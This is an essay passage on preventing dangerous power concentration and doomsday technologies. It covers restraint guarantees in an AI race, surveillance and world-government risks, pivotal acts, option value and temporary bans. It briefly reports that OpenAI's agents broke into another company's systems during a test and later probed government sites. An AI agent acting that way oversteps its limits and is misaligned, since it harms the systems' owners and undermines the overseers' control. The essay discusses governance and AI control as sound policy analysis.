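Constitutional rules restrain a government at home but do little to reassure other countries. If one country is about to gain a large enough lead in AI to defeat every rival, and the rivals expect it to destroy them, they may attack while they still can. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that the advantage is technically possible, but point out that fear of it could cause a war anyway.

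An ordinary promise has two problems. Penalties that would hurt the United States today might have little effect on a country that dominated the world. Intentions can also change, since a new president may not share the old one's restraint, and even the same president may find overwhelming power tempting. Patell and Guest use a simple game to show how large the penalty must be. If an aggressive government would gain V from domination and lose m by breaking its promise, it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough.

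Spending money to show good faith does not help much either. An aggressive government gains even more by avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does, so it would willingly spend the same amount and wait.

A stronger measure, called a foreclosure guarantee, would have a government take steps now that make it extremely difficult or impossible to trample anyone later. The United States, for example, might build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even if the president orders it. If rivals were sure the guarantee worked, they would have no reason to worry about American intentions.

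Patell and Guest identify several obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse particular requests reliably.
- Rivals would have to verify that the known systems are harmless and also that no secret ones exist, which could require intrusive monitoring of American data centres.
- A harmless AI system could still help to invent some other technology that the government could use to trample its rivals.
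- A system that respects the guarantee might help to build a successor that does not.

Weapons could have similar restrictions. An "active shield" could fire only in response to an attack, but both sides would have reason to look for ways to deceive it. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a certain border is simpler, because it only has to detect its location. The United States could also keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country, which could destroy them if the United States broke its promises. Patell and Guest consider such measures speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

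Partial reassurance may still prevent a war. Suppose a rival sees a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 90 percent chance that Washington would then trample the rival. The overall chance of being trampled is about 32 percent. Lowering the last figure to 70 percent reduces the overall chance to about 25 percent, which would be enough to prevent a war if the rival would start one only when the chance exceeded 30 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest find restraint much more feasible when rivals are uncertain than when they are certain of being trampled.

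A guarantee of national sovereignty would not protect people from their own governments. An American president who could not violate China's sovereignty might still be able to seize permanent power at home, and the guarantee would also shield foreign dictators from outside interference. Preventing a coup would require AI systems to refuse orders from their own country's leaders, as Davidson and his co-authors propose, and the same technical obstacles would apply.

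The most ambitious solution to the successor problem is to build AI that will help create new AI only if the new system keeps the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this carries major risks. The ability to change an AI system's goals is an important protection against accidents, and the guarantee would deliberately remove some of it. People could also use the same technique to lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. For example, a government that knew how to make every later AI system respect other countries' borders could use that knowledge to make those systems keep it in office.

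## The danger in the power that enforces a foreclosure

A government able to stop everyone on Earth from building a doomsday weapon could probably also stop them from founding an opposition party. Both require knowing what people are doing in private and stepping in before they finish. If the enforcer of a ban becomes a ruler nobody can remove, people end up with the lock-in they were trying to prevent, even though perhaps nobody would have built the weapon.

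### A pause that might never end

The long reflection would need more enforcement than a ban on a single weapon, because humanity would have to avoid irreversible steps for centuries. Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary, since many small local choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. Nobody decided that the world's cities should depend on cars, for example, and rebuilding them would take generations.

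Preventing all such change would require supervising most of ordinary life. Hanson thinks coordination on that scale would amount to world government, and he doubts that it would end on time. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values would see it as proper, even ideal. And if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Suppose twenty regions must all agree, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of voting to end the reflection. The chance that all twenty vote to end it is only about 12 percent, and another vote wouldn't help if the same regions refused again.

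This objection is much weaker against a short list of bans. Hanson himself says that preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics, would take far less coordination. Supporters of the long reflection could also reduce the coordination needed by allowing changes that are difficult but possible to reverse. But some of these changes are permanent in practice, so somebody would still have to decide which ones to allow.

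Even a short list may require momentous decisions. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), points out that the long reflection is meant to begin only after humanity has reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero. His example is nuclear war, because people understand the technology fairly well and the danger comes mainly from politics. He thinks removing that danger would take radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create either is the kind of question people were meant to settle during the reflection.

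Keeping the reflection going raises the same problem. A group that expects a large reward for being the first to explore the galaxy has a selfish reason to leave early. If others expect it to leave, waiting is worth less to them, so they have more reason to leave first. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. He considers whether a powerful enough computer could finish the reflection in a few days, before anybody lost patience, but humanity might set itself on a bad path while building it.

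Stocker is right that people cannot postpone every important decision until they are safe. But some ways of reducing risk close off many more options than others. Two governments that scrap half their warheads under inspection can build new ones if the agreement fails, whereas a single power that has disarmed everyone else may never give up its monopoly. His argument is a reason to prefer measures like the inspected cuts, even though they leave more risk.

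### Totalitarianism with nobody outside it

On Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government could become totalitarian and stay that way. Foreign rivals and the deaths of leaders ended or softened the main totalitarian regimes of the past. To last, a regime therefore needs successors as committed as its founders. But it cannot keep them ignorant of the outside world without falling behind its rivals, and what they learn about it tends to demoralise them.

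A world government would have no rivals. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes Caplan on what might follow. Its elite would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and might prefer to, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against only those changes that threaten the regime. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by such a government could not escape by moving elsewhere.

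Caplan also has a view about how people would come to accept a world government. An older edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by an organisation that gives career advice, explains that he sees fascism and communism as movements that believed the world faced a grave danger and demanded great sacrifices to meet it. Fear of engineered pandemics could have the same effect. In a passage of his chapter that he quotes on Econlib (2008), he warns that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for at least a thousand, at 5 percent. (He adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over it.)

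The current edition of the profile puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. 80,000 Hours agrees that totalitarians could capture institutions created to control dangerous technologies, but thinks the world may need such institutions. It leaves open how to weigh the danger of capture against the danger from the technologies.

Free and prosperous neighbours do not reliably bring a regime down. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, beside one of the most successful economies in Asia. A reader of Caplan's 2005 post also replied that a would-be world dictator would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers, because there would be no foreign enemy to blame. That is a fair point, but the threat of a doomsday weapon could provide another excuse.

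A world without central power also risks what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition can push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, because anyone who refuses to go along loses. Early farmers were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over it. Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between states or a lasting advantage of defence over attack could each prevent such a future. Suppose the first has a 30 percent chance of happening, and each of the others has a 30 percent chance if those before it fail. The chance that none happens is then 0.7³, or about 34 percent. After quoting Caplan's warning, Assadi suggests that cooperation between states may be a more promising aim than world government.

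### Bostrom's remedies and his own doubts about them

Bostrom defends stronger enforcement while accepting most of these worries. The Next Web (2019) lists the four ways he sees to stabilise the world if his vulnerable world hypothesis is true: restrict technological development, make sure no large population has the usual human range of motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance.

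He expects much less from the first two than from the others. Preventive policing stops individuals before they commit a crime, while global governance deals with states. Each needs the other, because someone could build the weapon in a single country that neglects its policing.

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show how far preventive policing might have to go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", his ironic name for a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and machines watch the officers for abuse. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth, at about $140 a person each year, would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income.

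Bostrom's list of the dangers is as alarming as Caplan's. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use it to hunt down people with unusual beliefs, and people who knew that everything they said was recorded might stop saying anything interesting. A world government would have a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology or an interest group captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. Bostrom also warns against "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that somebody could switch to repressive use at any time, which is risky to build even if nobody intends to use it that way.

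Bostrom says, in a passage reproduced in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, that his argument gives only a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that even this goes too far, and that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. A critic commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version notes that Bostrom makes the strength of his reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

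Uncertainty about Bostrom's hypothesis weakens the case for total surveillance. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 percent chance has only a tenth of the reason for surveillance that a convinced believer has, but the danger that somebody will abuse the system is just as great whether or not the hypothesis is true.

### One actor ending the danger alone

Some people who worry about very powerful AI have considered a *pivotal act*, in which one actor uses a decisive advantage to end the danger by itself, without treaties or police. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned about extinction from AI for two decades, discusses the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Building a safe system does little good if a careless developer builds a deadly one a few months later, so, on this reasoning, the careful developer must use its own system to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky's example is destroying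 all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He offers it to show roughly how powerful such an act would have to be, and says it is not what he would actually do.

The proposal needs nobody's agreement, which makes it attractive if governments are slow or divided. It is also a severe case of the unilateralist's curse, because any developer that wrongly believes it is the careful one can go ahead.

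In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a plan to disable every other AI project does harm before anyone carries it out. A company with such a plan threatens the other projects and the governments that rely on them, which gives them reason to hurry, hide their work or strike first. People inside the company also trust each other less, since a few of them may soon control the most powerful technology in the world. Critch would rather have developers produce convincing evidence of danger, so that people outside the company can help decide on and enforce restrictions.

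Defenders can answer that this may take longer than the world has. People had a similar argument between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell suggested using that monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy, under threat of war if necessary. The United States did not, and more than 75 years of nuclear rivalry have followed without a nuclear war. Luck played a part, but this history should still lower confidence that a single actor has to act now because nothing else can work.

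A pivotal act would also be hard to finish. Factories could replace the destroyed chips, so whoever destroyed them would have to prevent that year after year, becoming a permanent enforcer that nobody had authorized.

### Comparing ruin with capture

A simple model shows when enforcement protects future choice and when it reduces it. Suppose that without enforcement there is a 0.3 percent chance each year that somebody causes ruin. The chance that the future stays open for a century is then 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. Enforcement lowers the yearly chance of ruin to 0.05 percent, but it adds a chance of capture, in which the enforcer, or someone who seizes its powers, takes control. Suppose for now that capture is permanent.

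The two hazards add up, so if capture has a 0.1 percent chance a year, the total is 0.15 percent and the future has about an 86 percent chance of staying open. If capture has a 0.4 percent chance a year, the total is 0.45 percent and the chance of staying open falls to 64 percent, which defeats the purpose of the foreclosure.

| After 100 years | Ruined | Captured | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
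| No enforcement | 26% | 0% | 74% |
| Enforcement, capture 0.1% a year | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| Enforcement, capture 0.25% a year | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| Enforcement, capture 0.4% a year | 4% | 32% | 64% |

Enforcement helps only if it reduces the yearly risk of ruin by more than it raises the yearly risk of capture. Here, that means the added risk of capture must stay below 0.25 percent a year. Even in the favourable case, enforcement mainly delays the loss of choice, keeping the future open for about 670 years on average instead of 330. In the worst case, the average falls to about 220 years.

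A pivotal act concentrates the danger at the start. Suppose it would lower the yearly chance of ruin to 0.05 percent with no later risk of capture, but might go wrong on the first day by causing a catastrophe or leaving whoever carried it out in permanent control. Over the century, it would then be better than doing nothing only if the chance of a first-day failure were below about 22 percent. The assumption of no later risk of capture is generous, since somebody has to keep stopping the chip factories.

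Caplan's estimates favor enforcement more than his warnings do. His chapter gives lasting totalitarianism a 25 percent chance if the number of independent countries falls to one, and 0.1 percent if the number does not fall. Spread evenly over a thousand years, 25 percent is about 0.03 percent a year, far below the limit of 0.25 percent. The yearly figure would be higher if the world government existed for only part of that time. Caplan could also reject the 0.3 percent yearly chance of ruin. If that chance were only 0.02 percent, a world government with a 0.03 percent yearly chance of capture would do more harm than good even if it removed the danger of ruin completely.

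### What the percentages leave out

In the model, capture is permanent, but people might escape it. Suppose that in the table's worst case, where the chance of capture is 0.4 percent a year, people under a tyranny have a 2 percent chance of escaping each year, so that tyrannies last 50 years on average. The chance of ruin stays at 0.05 percent a year. The chance that the future is open after a century is then about 81 percent, compared with 64 percent if capture is permanent. After a thousand years it is about 51 percent, compared with 5 percent without enforcement, because nobody recovers from ruin. Enforcement gives a better chance of an open future after a century if tyrannies last, on average, no more than a little over a hundred years.

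The chance of escaping a tyranny depends partly on how the foreclosure is enforced. A network of cameras built to catch people making pathogens would also catch people planning an uprising, so stronger enforcement might make a tyranny last longer. In a forum discussion, *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist doubts that any regime could hold down a biological species for tens of thousands of generations, since people might evolve to resist better. Others reply that the regime could control who has children, or that a dictator might stop ageing, but nobody has any data on this.

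An escape from tyranny may also come too late to prevent permanent loss. The older 80,000 Hours profile quotes Ord's distinction between an existential catastrophe and a "dark age". A tyranny was a dark age if it ends and leaves humanity with all its former chances. But if the survivors are much more likely to collapse than to recover, most of the loss is permanent even though the regime has gone.

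The table also counts ruin and capture as equally bad, which is correct for retained choice if both are permanent, but people may care about other things. Suppose permanent tyranny is *b* times as bad as extinction. With a 0.4 percent chance of capture, the expected loss is 0.26 without enforcement and 0.04 + 0.32*b* with it, so enforcement is better if *b* is below about 0.7. Someone who thinks life under a dictator would usually be worth living might choose a *b* that low. With the lower chance of capture, enforcement is better unless *b* is above about 2.3. People who give priority to preventing suffering may well choose a *b* that high, and they would reject even the enforcer that keeps the future open most often.

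Finally, the first row of the table puts the chance of tyranny without enforcement at zero, which is too low because a dictator could rise by ordinary conquest. Only the risk an enforcer adds should count against it, and an enforcer that also stopped would-be conquerors might remove more risk than it added. But the added risk may grow over time, as officials find new uses for their powers and the public gets used to them, and a constant yearly rate would leave out that growth.

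### Enforcers with less power

Since capture matters as much as ruin, a weak enforcer can be as good as a strong one. If inspectors only halved the yearly chance of ruin, from 0.3 to 0.15 percent, but posed no risk of capture, the future would have an 86 percent chance of staying open for a century, the same as with the strong enforcer in the favourable case.

The simplest way to limit an enforcer's power is to give it a narrow mandate, but a written mandate is easy to stretch. Building the limit into the equipment is safer. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on instruments for checking that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon. These instruments measure the contents in detail but show the inspector only a red or green light, so inspections don't reveal how the weapon works. Because they only check for weapons plutonium, an official could not use them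 to find dissidents.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, mostly monitors materials. Its inspectors count and seal stocks and check whether enough is missing to make a bomb, which they take to be about 8 kilograms of plutonium. They don't need to know anything about a country's newspapers or elections to do this.

Inspection fails if inspectors look only where a government invites them. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site and found its declared material in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same site. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but accepting it is voluntary. In 1992 inspectors found evidence that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared,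 but the IAEA had no power to stop it. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Mutual inspection avoids creating a central body with sole control of the information. Argentina and Brazil both had secretive nuclear programmes in the 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint agency under which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities, and neither country has built a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and destroyed 2,692 of them. These arrangements suit a few governments that already control their own territory, but they do little about a terrorist group with a laboratory.

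A stronger enforcer can be fairly safe if no single body controls it. Suppose enforcement requires the consent of any three of five independent bodies, and each has a 10 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands during a century. The chance that at least three do is about 0.9 percent. Requiring all five to consent lowers the risk to 0.001 percent, but then a single corrupt or stubborn body can block all enforcement, and the chance that at least one falls into the wrong hands is 41 percent. These figures hold only if the bodies are independent, which they would not be if all five ran the same AI system with the same secret loyalty.

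A 1946 American government report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal applied this idea to territory. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, with the plants spread across many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and could respond. The United States presented a modified version to the United Nations that included punishments no government could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working.

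The UN Security Council is more likely to fail to act than to seize too much power, because five governments each have a veto. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation that had blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for chemical weapons attacks, and the investigation ended.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had helped run that investigation. Its inspectors have a good record with stocks that governments declare, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all of them, more than 70,000 tonnes. They have a harder time with hidden stocks. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government did so in the treaty's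 first 25 years.

Inspectorates have had trouble with capture too, mostly by powerful member states. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, and an international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful. During the 1990s American intelligence officers used the UN commission that was disarming Iraq as cover for spying on the Iraqi government. The news came out in 1999 and badly damaged the commission, which the Security Council replaced at the end of that year. Both cases did harm, but neither gave anyone lasting power over a country, let alone the world. The agencies had no armies and mostly controlled information about weapons.

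How well light enforcement works therefore depends on the weapon. Bomb-grade material is scarce and fairly easy to count. If someone found a way to end civilization with common materials, inspectors couldn't track them, and governments would have to monitor people instead. Suppose surveillance identified 99 percent of the roughly 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand. The police would have to investigate 8 million innocent people, and about 80 dangerous ones would still go undetected.

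## Foreclosing an option for now or for good

Banning a technology can be a mistake, and so can lifting a ban. If people are unsure how dangerous a technology is, they could ban it for a few years, study it and then decide. This would leave future people more options than a permanent ban would, and far more than an irrevocable one. But anyone hoping to build the technology could wait for the ban to expire.

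### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out how to value this kind of delay in the 1970s. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. He has a good idea what the crops would earn, but nobody knows what the standing forest is worth, because its species might contain valuable genetic information. He can't get the forest back once he clears it, but if he waits, he can still clear it later, when he knows more. The *quasi-option value* is the value of the information he gains by putting off the irreversible decision.

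Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict the irreversible activity somewhat.

The same reasoning counts against promising to preserve the forest forever. An owner who waits keeps the forest in the meantime, just as he would under the promise, and he can still choose to preserve it when he knows more. The OECD therefore concludes that waiting is always better than committing to permanent preservation, as long as the crops might turn out to be worth more than the forest.

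Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be worth +60 or −100. Permitting it now is worth −20 on average, and banning it permanently is worth 0. If people ban it until they know its value, then permit it only if it is good, they have an even chance of gaining 60 or nothing, which is worth +30 on average. The quasi-option value is how much waiting improves on the better of the two immediate decisions, so here it is 30.

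This assumes that the temporary ban works. Suppose a harmful technology has a probability q of slipping through, perhaps because officials misread the evidence or give in to lobbying. The revocable ban is then worth 30 − 50q, and the irrevocable one is better only if q is above 0.6, which would require a government that is very bad at keeping bans. But if the harmful outcome is worth −1,000, the revocable ban is worth 30 − 500q, and the irrevocable one is better once q is above 0.06.

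| Policy | Possible harm of −100 | Possible harm of −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | −20 | −470 |
| Ban irrevocably | 0 | 0 |
| Ban until the truth is known | +30 | +30 |
| The same, with q = 0.1 | +25 | −20 |

In general, the limit on q is 60 divided by the size of the harm. For a technology that could end civilization, the limit might be a tiny fraction of a percent, which seems to settle the matter in favour of irrevocable bans.

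Preserving future choice doesn't always require an irrevocable ban, because irrevocable bans can fail too. Niger's unamendable term limit, for example, lasted only ten years. A revocable ban is still better if the added risk of a harmful technology slipping through is small enough. So the case for irrevocability depends on how much likelier a ban is to fail because people are allowed to lift it. If the greatest danger is a secret laboratory, which would ignore either kind of ban, the difference may be small.

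Waiting also has no quasi-option value unless somebody learns something. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value captures the value of learning, assuming people preserve the asset for now. A ban intended to be temporary may be permanent in practice if it also stops the research people need to judge the technology.

The evidence also has to be good. Suppose a test gives the right answer about the technology 90 percent of the time. If the possible harm is −100, people should lift the ban after a favourable result, and waiting is worth 22 instead of 30. If the possible harm is −1,000, a favourable result still leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster. Lifting the ban would then be worth −46, so people should leave it in place. The test would have to be right more than 94 percent of the time to justify lifting the ban. A revocable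 ban on something extremely dangerous could last as long as an irrevocable one because nobody produces good enough evidence.

Economists have rarely measured quasi-option value, so it is hard to say how much it matters in practice. In one study the OECD describes, Bulte and colleagues estimated it for tropical forests in Costa Rica. Quasi-option value justified preserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

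### Bans that expire unless somebody renews them

Advanced AI might make irrevocable bans possible for the first time, because people could build systems that enforce a rule indefinitely. Partly for this reason, MacAskill wants governments to make major new laws and institutions *explicitly temporary* (*Better Futures*, 2025). Each would lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless governments reauthorised it. The limit could also be a set amount of computation, which would make sense if AI systems did centuries' worth of thinking in a few years.

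MacAskill cites Jefferson's argument that laws should lapse after 19 years, but points out that the argument would not apply if the present generation were immortal. He suspects that immortal people should, over long enough periods, treat their future selves as different people with their own claim not to be bound.

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments created it in 1964 under interim agreements. In 1969 they began to negotiate definitive ones, which took effect in 1973. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Those countries gained from the second negotiation. The American share of the votes started at about 61 percent, and the definitive agreements limited every member to 40 percent.

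In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar study Intelsat as a possible model for an international project to build advanced AI. They acknowledge several differences between the two cases, including that the United States depends more on its allies for advanced AI than it did for satellites. They don't claim that such a project is the right approach.

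The more important difference for a ban on doomsday weapons is what happens if the talks fail. A breakdown at Intelsat would have disrupted telephone calls and television broadcasts, but it would not have endangered everyone's lives. MacAskill recommends temporary commitments mainly for questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and how to use resources in space, whereas hardly anyone is unsure whether to allow a weapon that could kill everyone.

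Under an expiry clause, a law lapses if governments cannot agree to keep it. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026. Suppose governments must renew a ban every 20 years, with a 2 percent chance each time that they let it lapse while the technology is still dangerous. By the fourth renewal, the chance of such a lapse is almost 8 percent, above the 6 percent limit in the example with a harm of 1,000.

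A ban can be scheduled for review without being set to expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long it should continue, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. It is now permanent but not irrevocable, since its members could change it and any member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea did.

A ban that continues by default, however, may outlast the reason for it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider the decision by 1990. The suspension is still in force because lifting it requires three-quarters of the votes, and many members now oppose whaling regardless of how many whales there are. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

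When an option would end future choice, keeping a ban on it too long, as the whaling commission did with whaling, is much safer than ending the ban too early. Governments that keep a ban on mirror life 40 years too long can still lift it, but if they let it lapse too early, they may have no chance to restore it. An expiry date seems better for most other subjects, including the ones MacAskill has in mind.

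MacAskill cautions in a footnote that governments might spend enormous resources competing for influence over the new terms as a renewal date approaches.

### Whether short pauses grow or lapse

A short ban can become a long one if people keep renewing it. Rulers reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity similarly, by using each term in power to secure a longer one. A set of values can also become locked in gradually, without any single ruler. MacAskill thinks the American founders might end up shaping the very distant future if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the resulting order includes AI-enforced institutions based on the liberal ideas in the US Constitution.

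He hopes the one-month pause he suggests for AI development could grow by the same process. If the leading country has a 90 percent chance of renewing the pause at the end of each month, it lasts ten months on average and has about a 31 percent chance of lasting a year. If each renewal is instead twice as long as the period before, with the same chance of renewal, the pause has a 53 percent chance of lasting more than ten years, because that takes only six renewals.

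But a ruler gains from extending his own term, whereas a country that leads in AI gives up part of its lead each time it extends a pause. If it follows its own interests, it will probably end the pause too early. The officials who enforce the pause, however, have a reason to prolong it, since their jobs and powers depend on it.

Temporary pauses in nuclear testing have sometimes ended in new tests and sometimes lasted for decades. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the following month exploded the largest bomb ever tested. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause on American tests. President Bill Clinton extended it several times, and by the end of 2025 the country had gone 33 years without a nuclear test explosion.

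The second pause was much easier to keep because the Soviet Union no longer existed and American scientists had data from more than a thousand earlier tests. A pause is more likely to become permanent when the country that pauses has little to lose. A government racing to build superintelligence is in a position more like that of 1961.

AI companies paused some of their own work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI described its pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July, it stopped part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began to release a new flagship model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

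In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in work on its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause has no end date, and OpenAI itself decides when it has met the condition for resuming.

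So far these pauses have followed a different pattern from the one MacAskill hopes for. OpenAI's two-week pause ended, and further trouble with its agents led to the next one. There was no sign that the first pause had persuaded anyone to take more time for reflection. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because the pauses were short and each company acted alone while competitors kept working.

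Companies can also withdraw a promise to pause before they have to keep it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge is hard to keep when only one company has made it.

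### Agreements that people can only reach early

The argument for waiting assumes that better information will help people decide. Fin Moorhouse points out in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some good agreements are possible only while people are still ignorant. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while neither knows whether the house will burn, but not once it is on fire.

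His most important example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. Suppose each country controls 10 units of resources today, and each has a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage that would leave it with 10,000 units and the other with 1. They could instead agree in advance to have 5,000 units each.

Moorhouse assumes that both countries care about proportions, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000, so an even gamble between them is worth no more than a guaranteed 100 units, which is a fiftieth of what the agreement offers.

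The gain from the agreement shrinks as the likely winner becomes clear. A country with probability p of winning values the gamble at 10,000 to the power of p. That exceeds 5,000 once p is above about 92 percent, so the country would then refuse an even split. It might still offer its rival something, but a rival with a 5 percent chance of winning would settle for less than 2 units.

An even split would also be a protective foreclosure, because it would prevent either country from dominating the world. The agreement has to bind both countries before they know who would win, because the winner would no longer need it. They already know that the loser would suffer badly, so they would learn nothing by waiting except who would win. By contrast, when people are considering a ban on a technology that may or may not be dangerous, waiting lets them find out whether it is before they make an irreversible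 decision.

Moorhouse considers making the agreement temporary. The first stage might cover only the resources people are likely to use within 20 years, with further negotiations near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. He thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

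But a fixed term could also ruin the agreement. When it ends, the stronger country can demand better terms, so the weaker one loses most of the protection it wanted. Both can foresee this and therefore have a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position while the agreement is in force, which might make it collapse early. Intelsat's renegotiation weakened its strongest member, but a global satellite network needed ground stations in other countries, whereas a country with a decisive advantage in AI might not need anyone else's cooperation.

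Moorhouse admits that no higher authority could enforce such a deal between two great powers. They might keep growing at the same rate under mutual inspection, so that neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating once. They might also build AI systems that enforce the terms, even against the country that installed them. He is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not.

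The larger objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Moorhouse takes this seriously, especially for private deals that trade away claims to future wealth. He recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

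He suggests several safeguards. People might have to show they understand a deal before they enter it. Courts, perhaps with help from AI, could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Or society could limit how much anyone may commit, for example to 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. Such a limit would suit countries too, since they could settle who may not dominate whom and leave most other questions open.

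An early agreement between two countries has to stop either from leaving alone, because the first to gain a decisive advantage would want to leave. It does not have to be irrevocable, since it can still allow the two to change it together. A treaty that a member can leave with three months' notice gives too little protection against domination, and one that nobody can ever change would also preserve its mistakes.

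If changes were allowed by joint consent, the two governments could agree to divide the world between them at everyone else's expense. Requiring more countries to consent would make that harder, but a few of them could then block any change, as in Hanson's objection to ending the long reflection by consensus.

### Whether a ban on superintelligence should ever end

Superintelligence is the hardest case because its opponents and supporters both claim to be keeping the future open. Opponents fear that people who build it will lose control of it and have no further say in what happens, while supporters fear that people who refuse to build it will lose the best futures available to them.

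Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should refuse to allow AI that is autonomous, general and more capable than people. They would do this mainly by limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train and run it, and would still allow powerful AI tools that stay under human control. His proposal would therefore close few options, though the limits on computing would affect an entire industry.

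In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want the prohibition to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

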